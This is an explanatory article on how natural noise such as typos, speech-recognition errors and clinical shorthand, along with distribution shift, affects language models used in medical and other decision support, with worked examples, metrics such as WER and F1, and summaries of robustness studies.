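# Natural noise and out-of-distribution stress tests for language models used in decision support

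## What noise, distribution shift and decision support mean

A language model is a program that continues text. It can respond to a patient's message, a witness statement or a military situation report with a summary, an answer or a recommendation. People now use this output to help decide on treatment, legal claims and military plans. Most tests of these models use clean, edited text, but the text people work with in practice is rarely clean. People mistype, speech recognition software transcribes words incorrectly, and staff leave out facts when they copy records between forms. Natural noise means errors and irregularities that arise in ordinary writing, speaking, transcribing or record keeping, without any intent to mislead a model.

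Researchers study the effects of noise and distribution shift in two main ways. They compare a model's answers to clean and noisy versions of the same case, or they test the model on cases from a source, time, place or population that differs from a stated reference set.

### How a language model produces an answer

Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and every token comes from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes these rows through many layers of calculation, in which the numbers for each token change according to the tokens around it. The result is a probability for every token in the list, as a candidate for the next piece of text. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text until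 the answer is complete. For an input x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the input and on everything the model has already produced, so a difference near the start of an answer can affect the rest of it. A misspelling usually changes the input tokens. For example, a tokenizer may keep "chest" whole but break "chset" into fragments. The model can still reach the same answer because its training text contains many misspellings.

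Software can pick the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same message can get different answers on different runs. It can also pick the most probable token every time, which should give identical answers but in practice doesn't always. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reran unchanged questions this second way and found that 0.2% to 4.9% of repeat answers differed in whether they were correct. So if an answer changes after the message changes, that alone is weak evidence that the new wording caused it.

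### Decision support

Decision support is the use of a model to inform a decision that a person or institution makes. Medicine has the most developed rules for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees part of the field. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes tools ranging from alerts and reminders to patient summaries and help with diagnosis. For the study of noise, it is useful to distinguish tools by who, if anyone, reviews the model's output before it has consequences.

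When decision-support software advises a professional, that person can compare the advice with the chart or the case file. The FDA excludes such software from its definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also recommends that the output show missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which directly addresses noise. A known weakness of professional review is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA notes that this bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the professional has less time to consider anything else.

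A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom has no such reader, because the same person writes the message and acts on the reply. That person knows the facts of the case better than any clinician and may notice if the reply gets one wrong, but usually cannot judge the medical reasoning. Under the FDA's reading of the law, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. How the agency will treat the newest products is less clear. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a note from the law firm Covington, points out that the revision announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers.

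Automatic sorting assigns cases to a queue or route, often before anyone has read them closely. One of the FDA's examples is similar. A stroke algorithm uses a radiologist's reported findings and the admission information to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. The FDA counts it as a device because its output is specific and time-critical. Sorting errors are hard to catch because nobody opens the cases that the model ranked low.

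### A running example: one message about chest pain

The table gives four versions of a hypothetical patient's message to a clinic about chest pain. The right responses follow *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), a guideline for clinicians from NICE, the public body that issues health guidance in England.

| Version | Message | Right response to the text as it stands |
|---|---|---|
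| Clean | I'm 58. I had a tight pain across my chest for half an hour and was sweating a lot. It stopped two hours ago and I feel fine now. What should I do? | Emergency referral |
| Typing errors | Im 58. I had a tihgt pain acros my chest for half an hour and was swetaing a lot. It stoped two hours ago and I feel fine now. What shoud I do? | Emergency referral |
| Misheard | I'm 58. I had a tight pain across my chest for half an hour and was sweating a lot. It stopped two days ago and I feel fine now. What should I do? | Urgent same-day assessment |
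| Fact missing | I'm 58. I had a tight pain across my chest for half an hour and was sweating a lot. It stopped and I feel fine now. What should I do? | Ask when the pain stopped |

Chest pain that lasts longer than 15 minutes, or that comes with marked sweating, may indicate an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Once a clinician suspects one, the urgency depends largely on when the patient last had pain. NICE recommends emergency referral for people who are in pain now, and for people who are pain-free but had pain in the last 12 hours if a resting electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) is abnormal or unavailable. A patient writing from home has no ECG, so the clean message warrants an emergency referral. If the last episode was 12 to 72 hours ago, NICE recommends urgent same-day assessment. If it was more than 72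 hours ago and there are no complications, NICE recommends a detailed clinical assessment, after which the clinician decides whether to refer and how urgently.

The typing errors do not change the correct answer, because any reader can still recover the meaning. If a model sends a patient to hospital when the message is typed cleanly but recommends booking an appointment when the same message contains typing errors, one of the two recommendations is wrong.

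Suppose the patient instead telephones, and speech recognition software writes "two days" for "two hours". Only one word in 33 is wrong, a word error rate of about 3%, and the sentence still reads naturally. The correct response to the text is now same-day assessment, but the patient still needs an emergency referral, so a model that interprets the text correctly will give bad advice. A model cannot correct this error from the text alone; somebody has to check the recording or ask the patient. The error changes the recommendation only because the message says that the pain has stopped. If the patient were still in pain, both "two hours" and "two days" would lead to an emergency referral.

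Without the time of the last episode, the case could have any level of urgency. NICE tells clinicians to check when the last episode was, so the right response is to ask. A sorting system that cannot ask might reasonably treat the case as an emergency, which is also the label the clean version gets. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the model had the information it needed.

### Distribution shift

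Take all the messages that the clinic receives in a year, each with its right response. The distribution of these data describes how often each combination of message and response occurs. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the correct output. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which people built or tested a system and the data it meets in use. The common kinds of shift correspond to different ways of splitting the same quantity:

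P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts as follows; the examples apply its scheme to the clinic.

- Covariate shift, in the inputs: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Patients start writing on their phones, with the same complaints and more typing errors.
- Label shift, in the frequency of outcomes: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. The clinic takes over an emergency line, and the share of messages that need emergency referral rises from one in fifty to one in five, though the emergencies themselves read as before.
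- Concept shift, in the relation between input and correct answer: P(Y | X) changes. A new guideline moves the 12-hour limit to 24 hours, and the right response to "it stopped 18 hours ago" changes overnight.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a standard camera example, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The terms for kinds of shift are not settled, so two papers that both report "concept shift" may have measured different things. Tamang and colleagues recognize only two main kinds, covariate and concept shift, and tie concept shift largely to new categories that appear after training, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

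Natural noise can also cause more than one kind of distribution shift. Typing errors that leave the meaning clear are a covariate shift. Errors by transcription software can be a concept shift if "the correct answer" means the right action for the patient. If the software sometimes writes "days" for "hours", some of the patients whose text says "two days ago" actually said "two hours ago" and need an ambulance.

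A shift can also happen without any visible event. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that shifts often build up and degrade performance gradually, and that even an update to a sensor's software can cause one. An update to a clinic's dictation software could similarly change the notes it produces, even if nobody at the clinic changed the model.

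### Out of distribution, relative to a reference set

Data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source, time, place or population than a stated reference set. The reference set needs to be stated because whether a text is OOD depends on what it is compared with. For example, the same misspelled sentence can be unlike anything in one model's training data but common in another's.

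In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typing errors. A story with typing errors is therefore wholly out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model. They fed it text character by character so that a misspelling could not also change how the text was split into tokens. They concede that a true OOD set is hard to define for models trained on web-scale data, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data as blurry.

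Broad training makes many inputs less unusual to a model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, but it also means that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data, and then fail when the task's goals or hidden assumptions change. Familiar kinds of errors can also still reduce accuracy. When Suresh and colleagues inserted single-character errors into 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors.

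For a commercial model whose training data are secret, the earlier test is usually the practical reference set. Readers can check an "OOD" claim only if it names the reference set, as in "OOD relative to edited exam questions" or "OOD relative to this hospital's notes before 2025".

### Stress tests and average scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and its result is usually an average, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly. A stress test evaluates a system under deliberately hard or changed conditions to find where it fails. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) start from a contract, which is an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and treat a stress test as a set of inputs designed so that they can prove the statement false. An example of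 a contract is "Typing errors that leave the meaning clear should not change the referral."

Stress tests can take three forms. A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set into groups, such as messages from patients over and under 75, and compares the scores. A shifted evaluation computes the average score on data from a changed distribution, such as transcribed calls in place of typed messages. A contrastive evaluation changes one input in a controlled way, such as by adding typos to a message about chest pain, and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

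Stress tests are useful because models with the same average score can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. The models scored about the same on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests. In later work on language models, Faghih and colleagues wrote each benchmark question in several equivalent wordings and measured A, the share of wordings that a model answers correctly. If a user asks a question in k different wordings, the chance that every answer is right is the average of Aᵏ over all questions, and the chance that at least one is right is the average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. Models with the same average A can differ on both measures when k is greater than 1.

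Two models can both average 80% accuracy if one answers 80% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while the other answers every question correctly in 80% of wordings. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model gets all five right on 80% of questions. The second does so on about 33%, although it almost always gets at least one right. A researcher with time to retry might prefer the second model. A clinic gets one message from each patient, in the patient's own words, so it should want to know which patients the model will fail.

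Real models show the same pattern. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the pair in opposite orders about half the time. On MMLU, two versions of Meta's Llama model had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but the older one was 10 points better at getting all five wordings of a question right and 9.3 points worse at getting at least one right. The wordings were careful paraphrases without errors, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of noise. They show that models with nearly equal averages can differ substantially in how consistently they answer when only the wording of a question changes.

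Stronger models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The selection of questions lowers the second figure, because every family of variants was based on a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

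Stress tests deliberately oversample difficult inputs, so a 10% failure rate on mistyped messages does not mean that a clinic will mishandle 10% of its patients. The clinic's rate also depends on how many of its messages contain typos and how bad those typos are.

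## What counts as natural noise and how it is measured

The misspelling "chset" in a patient's message can be natural, synthetic or adversarial noise, depending on how it got there. A patient who mistypes "chest" produces natural noise. A program that swaps two letters in every tenth word, often to imitate typing errors, produces synthetic noise. If a tester tries hundreds of misspellings and keeps "chset" because it makes the model withdraw a referral, it is adversarial noise.

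The distinction matters for interpreting a failure rate. The failure rate on a representative sample of natural errors estimates how often a model will fail ordinary users. A failure rate on synthetic errors applies to the rule the programmer wrote to generate them, which may not resemble real typing. Adversarial errors prove that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how often users would encounter it. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes four adversarial benchmarks that all take their misspellings from TextBugger, a tool for misleading models with small changes to the text. A poor score on one of these benchmarks is a reason for concern about attackers, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will fail patients who make ordinary typing mistakes.

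People also misspell on purpose. Somebody who writes "ki11" to get a threat past a content filter produces adversarial noise. A patient who writes "soooo much pain" is not trying to mislead anyone, so the spelling is natural noise, and it also gives the reader information about the pain.

### Early tests on machine translation

The division into natural and synthetic noise goes back to *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and ran translation programs on them. Those programs were far weaker than current language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still collect errors in much the same way.

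No collection of naturally misspelled talks with translations was available, so Belinkov and Bisk built a table of misspellings real people had made. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both Wikipedia corrections and learners' writing. They replaced every word in the talks that had a misspelling in the table, choosing one at random if there were several. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts, far more than most people get wrong. For comparison, they wrote four programs that made synthetic errors. One swapped two neighboring letters inside a word, one shuffled all the letters except the first and last, one shuffled the whole word, and one replaced a letter with one from an adjacent key.

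All of these errors made the translations much worse. Belinkov and Bisk scored them with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their French system scored 42.5 on clean text, 17.4 on text with natural errors, 8.3 with keyboard errors and 1.7 when the letters in each word were fully shuffled.

They then trained new versions of the system on text with errors in it. The version trained on keyboard errors recovered to 38.9 on keyboard errors but scored only 16.9 on natural ones, slightly worse than the version trained without errors. Training on natural errors raised that score to 36.0. In German and Czech too, no system trained only on synthetic errors could translate natural ones well. Some of the benefit of training on natural errors may come from repetition, since the training and test errors came from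 the same table and partly overlapped.

To find out why synthetic training had failed, Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the natural German errors. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem", which sounds the same as the correct "Trotzdem", and 32% as omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and extra letters. None of the four programs spelled by sound or left letters out, so the synthetic training data lacked both kinds of error. The exact shares are uncertain, since with 40 examples the 95% margin on a figure of 34% is about 15 percentage points either way, and learners wrote some of the German material. A program that drops letters is easy to write, but one that spells by sound needs pronunciation rules or data for the language.

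Researchers disagree about what to call a real misspelling that a program has moved into a new sentence. Belinkov and Bisk call it natural. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, call it synthetic because it is no longer in its original context. Sperduti and Moreo call it hybrid, which is the most informative label because a person made the error and a program placed it in the new sentence.

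### Where natural errors come from

The table sorts natural noise by origin. The Japanese example comes from a study described below, and the others are hypothetical.

| Origin | What the person meant | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | tight | tihgt |
| Spelling by sound | stomach ache | stumick ake |
| Second language | I have had this pain since Monday | I have this pain since Monday |
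| Input method (Japanese) | *sanka*, "participation" | *sanka*, "oxidation" |
| Speech recognition | two hours ago | two days ago |
| Scanning | 2.5 mg | 25 mg |
| Shorthand | short of breath today | SOB 2day |
| Formatting | No pain. Since Monday, dizzy. | no pain since monday dizzy |

Linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the right form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Keyboard slips are mostly mistakes, and they differ from one message to the next. Spelling by sound and second-language forms are more often errors, so the same person is likely to repeat them. Sperduti and Moreo describe an early study of call-center logs, emails and text messages which found that users repeated their own abbreviations and errors. A model that misreads one of these habits may respond wrongly to the same patient every time.

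Second-language writing differs from standard English in both phrasing and spelling, and the two do not seem to matter equally. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added errors to the instructions that ask a model for a translation, but not to the text being translated. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and measured the correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original. It was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified or unidiomatic phrasing. They attribute the gap between random and realistic spelling errors to the presence of realistic ones in the models' training data. The choice of instruction affected translation quality more than most realistic errors in it did.

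The damage often affected the form of the answer. Models added comments, repeated the source sentence or replied in the wrong language, while the translation itself often changed little. Schmidtová and colleagues generated their errors with programs and a language model, partly because examples from real learners are hard to find, so their results depend on how closely those errors resemble real learners' errors.

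How typing errors arise depends heavily on the writing system. Most people type Japanese by spelling the sounds in Roman letters, which software called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. The software may offer several words with the same sound, so someone who types *sanka* can pick "oxidation" instead of "participation", leaving no misspelling for a spell-checker to find. If they mistype the word as *sanak*, the software converts those letters into a meaningless string that looks nothing like the intended word.

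In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions, with and without simulated errors of these kinds. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the clean questions. Transposed keys lowered it to 56.2% and wrong keys to 54.2%, because both often turned a word into nonsense. Wrong words with the same sound lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or one or two questions in 384. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", but the year 2024 appeared right beside it, so the question could still be answered. Same-sounding errors could still do harm in a medical record, where the wrong word may replace the only mention of a drug or a symptom.

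Speech recognition errors, like the Japanese wrong-word errors, usually produce real words. Transcripts are irregular even when the software makes no errors, because people say "um", repeat themselves and abandon sentences. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, give these features their own category. They also list web addresses, hashtags, emojis, unusual capitals and switches between languages, which many programs delete before the text reaches a model.

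### Edit distance and word error rate

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, measures how far apart two strings are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and every other value follows from three smaller ones:

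d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the characters at positions i and j are the same, and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) illustrates the common cases with the word "finally". The misspellings "finlly", "fainally" and "finelly" are all one edit away. "Fianlly" is two edits away by the formula above, because swapping two letters takes two substitutions. Some versions of the measure count a swap as one edit.

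Edit distance does not measure how much the meaning changes. A single edit turns "I do not have chest pain" into "I do now have chest pain". "Chset" is two edits from "chest", but hardly anyone would misunderstand it.

Word error rate applies the same method to whole words, and it is the standard measure for speech recognition. A program aligns the transcript with a correct reference and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. If the reference has N words,

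WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts many words. *Beyond WER* (2026), a stress test of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, calculates the rate for a collection of recordings by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. Long conversations therefore count for more than short ones.

Suppose a patient says "I do not have chest pain now". If transcription software drops "not", the transcript reads "I do have chest pain now". If it drops "now", the transcript reads "I do not have chest pain". Each transcript is missing one of the seven words, so both have a word error rate of about 14%, but only the loss of "not" reverses the meaning. Losing "now" can still do harm, because a reader may no longer suspect that the patient had pain earlier in the day.

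Two recent studies try to measure what word error rate leaves out. *Beyond WER* adds a negation error rate, the percentage of conversations in which at least one clinically relevant item, such as fever, is present in one transcript and denied in the other. This measure would catch the lost "not" and ignore the lost "now", but it would miss "two days" for "two hours" because that error involves no negation. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), human raters decide whether an error changes their understanding of the patient's condition. They give 0 if it does not, as with a mistake in an address or an appointment, and 1 if it does but with minimal clinical impact. Such ratings can cover any type of error, but they take time and depend on the rater's judgment.

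### Collections of real errors

When a Wikipedia editor changes "recieve" to "receive", the page history keeps both versions, and a program can easily collect millions of such pairs. The *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) drew about 350,000 edits in many languages from similar histories on GitHub, a software-hosting site. Edit histories lack the errors that nobody noticed and those that writers fixed before saving. They also reflect what people write on these sites. Many of the most frequent edits in the Chinese and Japanese parts of the GitHub collection correct English words, because programmers mix English terms into other languages.

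Essays by language learners contain errors that edit histories seldom show, and teachers or linguists have often marked these errors by hand. In the Czech essays that Belinkov and Bisk used, annotators found wrong capitals, confused consonants, wrong pronouns and colloquial forms. Hand annotation is slow, and the collections are small. The Czech table listed errors for about 6,000 words, compared with 65,000 in the French table from Wikipedia. Learners' essays are also a poor guide to the mistakes fluent people make when typing in a hurry.

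Corrected records are the source of natural noise closest to decision support. A hospital may keep both the draft that its dictation software produced and the note that a doctor signed, and the differences show the software errors that the doctor caught. If the draft contains a wrong but plausible dose, such as "25 mg", the doctor may miss it, and the error will then be treated as correct text. Doctors also revise drafts for other reasons, such as adding a test result, and a program that compares the two versions cannot easily distinguish these changes from corrections.

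In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested nine models with 0.2 billion to 13 billion parameters in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. They searched Wikipedia's edit history for pairs of deleted and added words that were one character edit apart, then used these pairs to introduce errors into about 8% to 15% of the words in the test sets. Averaged over tasks and languages, scores fell by 2.3 points for the best model and 4.3 for the worst.

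Losses varied widely between tasks. On inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the models lost 4.4 to 6.5 points. When they had to recognize what a user wanted, such as playing an album, every model lost less than one point on average. Short commands contain fewer words in which errors can occur, and the word "album" alone may be enough to identify the request. In decision support, routing a message to the right department resembles recognizing a command, while checking whether a patient meets a referral criterion is closer to inference.

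Several choices in the study affect what its figures mean. It keeps only pairs that are one edit apart, which under the standard formula excludes swapped letters, one of the most common typing slips. Some pairs are not misspellings. One German example replaces "hören" (to hear) with "hörten" (heard), and on an inference question a change like that could alter the correct answer. Wikipedia's history contains few misspelled names, so for the third task, finding names in text, the researchers used a program that imitates keyboard errors. The overall range of 2.3 to 4.3 points therefore mixes hybrid and synthetic noise.

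A drop in accuracy can also be small because the model is weak. The smallest mT5 model lost 4.5 points on inference and the largest lost 4.4, but these similar drops don't show that the two are equally robust. The smallest started at 69% and the largest at 87%, so the smallest had much less accuracy to lose. All nine models are now old, but Suresh and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5-thinking-nano also loses accuracy.

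### How realism changes a test result

Ravichander and colleagues compared synthetic errors with typing errors that people made during the experiment. They used 1,190 questions that a model answers by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. Only the questions contained errors. For the synthetic version, each word had a 25% chance of having a letter replaced by a neighboring one on the keyboard. For the natural version, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed, so they could not correct their mistakes.

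The researchers scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct answer, and recall R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model's answer contains. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "about two hours ago" and the model answers "two hours", then P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The test score is the average F1 over all questions, times 100. Partial credit can make a model look better than it is for decision support. The answer "two days ago" also scores 0.67 if the correct answer is "two hours ago", although the mistake could delay an ambulance.

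| Errors in the question | Words affected | Average loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic typing errors | about 25% | 11.1 points |
| Natural typing errors | about 9% | 2.4 points |

A developer who saw only the synthetic result would think that typing errors reduce performance more than four times as much as the natural version suggests. Ravichander and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of affected words, which probably explains most of it, but not all. If losses grew in proportion to the share of affected words, synthetic errors at the natural rate would still lower the score by about 4 points, compared with 2.4 for natural errors. Which words contain the errors may also matter. In a separate test on BERT, a language model from 2018, errors in all the nouns and adjectives lowered the score by 11.7 points, while errors in all the pronouns, articles and conjunctions lowered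 it by 6.7.

The retyped questions also differ from ordinary typing in two ways. The typists had the correct text in front of them, so they rarely misspelled a word because they did not know it. Real users, unlike the typists, can see and correct what they type. The first difference lowers the error rate and the second raises it, but the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

For speech, by contrast, natural noise lowered scores more than synthetic noise did. When a synthetic voice read the questions aloud and Google's speech recognition transcribed them, the word error rate was 17% and the four models lost an average of 5.3 points. With human speakers, the word error rate rose to 31% and the average loss to 13.9 points. Synthetic speech is clear, with no background noise and few of the variations that make human speech hard to transcribe. A synthetic test can therefore overstate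 the harm from one kind of noise and understate the harm from another, and researchers can't correct for this without some natural data.

Word error rate does not capture every problem with the transcripts. Speech recognition often leaves out punctuation, and removing only the punctuation from clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. The researchers also read 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly from the original text but not from the transcript. In 14% of them, only the punctuation had changed, while another 28% had become meaningless.

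Synthetic tests did help in choosing between models. They ranked the four models in the same order as natural errors did, with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, in first place. Training BERT on synthetic errors also helped it with natural ones, raising its score on human speech from 67.1 to 75.9. This qualifies the older result from translation, since synthetic training can carry over to natural errors if the program reproduces them well enough. Here the training data had gone through a real speech recognition system, so it contained errors that such software makes.

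### Dialect and non-standard writing

The strongest objection to terms like "noise" and "misspelling" comes from sociolinguists. Sperduti and Moreo summarize their view that many so-called misspellings are variations that express a region, a group or an attitude. Calling these variations misspellings blames the writer for missing a norm, but some words have more than one accepted spelling, such as "labor" and "labour". Ordinary Arabic writing often leaves out the marks for short vowels, so readers may have to work out whether the same letters mean "grandfather" or "diligence", even though the writer has made no mistake.

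Al Sharou and colleagues call noise harmful if it distorts meaning or lowers a system's performance, and useful if it carries meaning the task needs. They tested this distinction with BERT on three tasks involving tweets. Converting everything to lowercase made the model worse at recognizing offensive language, perhaps because people shout in capitals, but better at the other two tasks. Removing all seven features they examined, including emojis, hashtags and punctuation, gave worse results than leaving the tweets unchanged. Removing only the features that had hurt performance on a given task improved the results. However, the researchers chose those features by their effect on the test scores, so some improvement would be likely even by chance.

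Their definition is less suitable for a stress test. If noise is harmful whenever it lowers performance, then a dialect that a model misreads is harmful noise, and the obvious remedy is to rewrite the patient's words, even though the model may be at fault. For decision support, a better criterion is whether someone who knows that way of writing would understand what the person meant. If so, the model should be able to handle it. For example, a British patient who writes that the pain began at "half seven" means 7:30. An annotator who doesn't know the expression may "correct" it to "seven", which moves the start of the pain by half an hour.

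People who build tests should label dialect and regional usage as variation, separately from errors, and have readers who know the variety check the labels. They should also keep the original text alongside any corrected version. Messages containing dialect or regional usage should stay in the test. If testers removed dialect because they don't count it as noise, they could not find out whether the model serves the people who write it.

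Fairness also requires separate results for different groups of writers. Suppose one patient in ten writes in a second language, and a model mishandles 20% of their messages but only 2% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate of 3.8% might look acceptable, even though the model fails one group ten times as often as the other. Measuring such gaps takes more data than most studies have. Ravichander and colleagues recorded four people, two with Indian accents, one with a Russian accent and one with a Scottish accent, reading the same 100 questions. Every model's score varied considerably from speaker to speaker. But they warn against treating the results as a comparison between groups, because each accent had only one or two speakers and the recording conditions differed.

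## Why working records are noisier than test questions

Nurses and mechanics write for colleagues who already know the patient or the machine. They often write between other tasks, and usually no one edits the text before it enters the record. Exam authors write for strangers and have time to include every fact the answer depends on. Reviewers then usually remove spelling mistakes and ambiguous wording before anyone sits the exam, so benchmarks that reuse exam questions start with text that has already been cleaned up.

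Speech recognition gives an idea of the gap, because researchers have run the same software on both kinds of material. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou et al., 2024) reports word error rates for one version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The rate was 2.7% on LibriSpeech (a benchmark of people reading audiobooks aloud), 36.4% on recordings of meetings, and 50% on Chicago police radio.

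Even researchers who set out to collect difficult material clean it first. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a training set from real air traffic recordings and kept 2.2% to 6.7% of each month's raw hours. They discarded clips that had a weak signal, lasted less than a second, or lacked a recognizable call sign, the spoken name that identifies an aircraft. Many of those clips were probably no use for their purpose, so the figures don't show how much of the radio traffic was unintelligible. But a controller can't skip transmissions because the signal is weak, and software that supports the controller will receive those transmissions too.

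### Haste and private shorthand

In *Noise in Brazilian Clinical Anamnesis*, Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues used a dictionary-based program to count noise in 8,411 notes from Brazil in which hospital staff had recorded patients' complaints and histories. The program flagged 10.78% of about 640,000 words, and 92% of the notes contained at least one flagged word.

The program flagged about one word in ten, but about nine in ten of the flagged words were abbreviations, such as "BEG" for *bom estado geral* (good general condition). Likely typing errors made up only about 1% of all words, and that figure depends on the dictionary. The researchers added unaccented spellings to it, so a missing accent often did not count as an error. But the program counted some cut-off words, such as "expansib", as typing errors.

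Abbreviations and typing errors also need different treatment. In the Brazilian notes, the ten most common abbreviations accounted for 43% of all abbreviations, so a short list would cover many of them. The ten most common typing errors accounted for less than 9% of all typing errors, and since most misspellings are rare, no list will contain them all.

An Italian project, described in *Violence detection explanation via semantic roles embeddings* (Mensa, Colla and colleagues, 2020), used such a list on more than 150,000 emergency room reports, most of which contained at least one word missing from a standard dictionary. Medical experts listed 248 common abbreviations, acronyms and typing errors, and a program replaced them with the full or correct form. It made 178,111 replacements, a little more than one per report. This count is a minimum for the amount of noise, because the program could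 only replace what was on the list.

Mensa and colleagues write that emergency staff are often in a hurry, which may explain the misspellings, and Carvalho and colleagues also point to time pressure in clinical work as an explanation. Neither study measured how much time the staff had.

The closest thing to a measurement is a comparison of two kinds of notes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, searched 50,000 surgical pathology reports and 26,786 emergency department notes for misspellings of the 1,000 most frequent words in each collection. The table shows how many different misspellings they confirmed.

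| Type of misspelling | Pathology reports | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter left out | 25 (52%) | 103 (49%) |
| Letter added | 10 (21%) | 32 (15%) |
| Letters swapped | 8 (17%) | 40 (19%) |
| Wrong letter | 2 (4%) | 27 (13%) |
| Several types at once | 3 (6%) | 9 (4%) |
| Total | 48 | 211 |

The emergency notes contained more than four times as many different misspellings, although there were only about half as many notes. These counts don't measure errors per word, because the study counted each misspelled form, such as "sucidal", once however often it occurred, and ignored forms that occurred fewer than five times. Workman and colleagues suggest working conditions as one possible reason for the difference, but the two groups of note writers also do different jobs and write about different things.

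The types of misspelling were similar in both collections, and about half were omissions. Belinkov and Bisk's four programs never left a letter out, so they would have missed the most common type of misspelling in clinical typing. The counts also exclude errors that produce another correctly spelled word, such as "not" for "now", because the method discarded those candidates.

In *Word-level Lexical Normalisation using Context-Dependent Embeddings*, Stewart, Liu and Cardell-Oliver (2019) corrected 10,000 accident reports from US mines by hand, with some automatic help. By their count, about 6% of the words, numbers and punctuation marks needed correction, and nearly half of these were abbreviations. One report reads "ee was standing next to komatsu and notied twinge in l shoulder", where "ee" means employee and "l" means left. Komatsu is a maker of mining equipment, so a spellchecker that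 changed the name would add an error.

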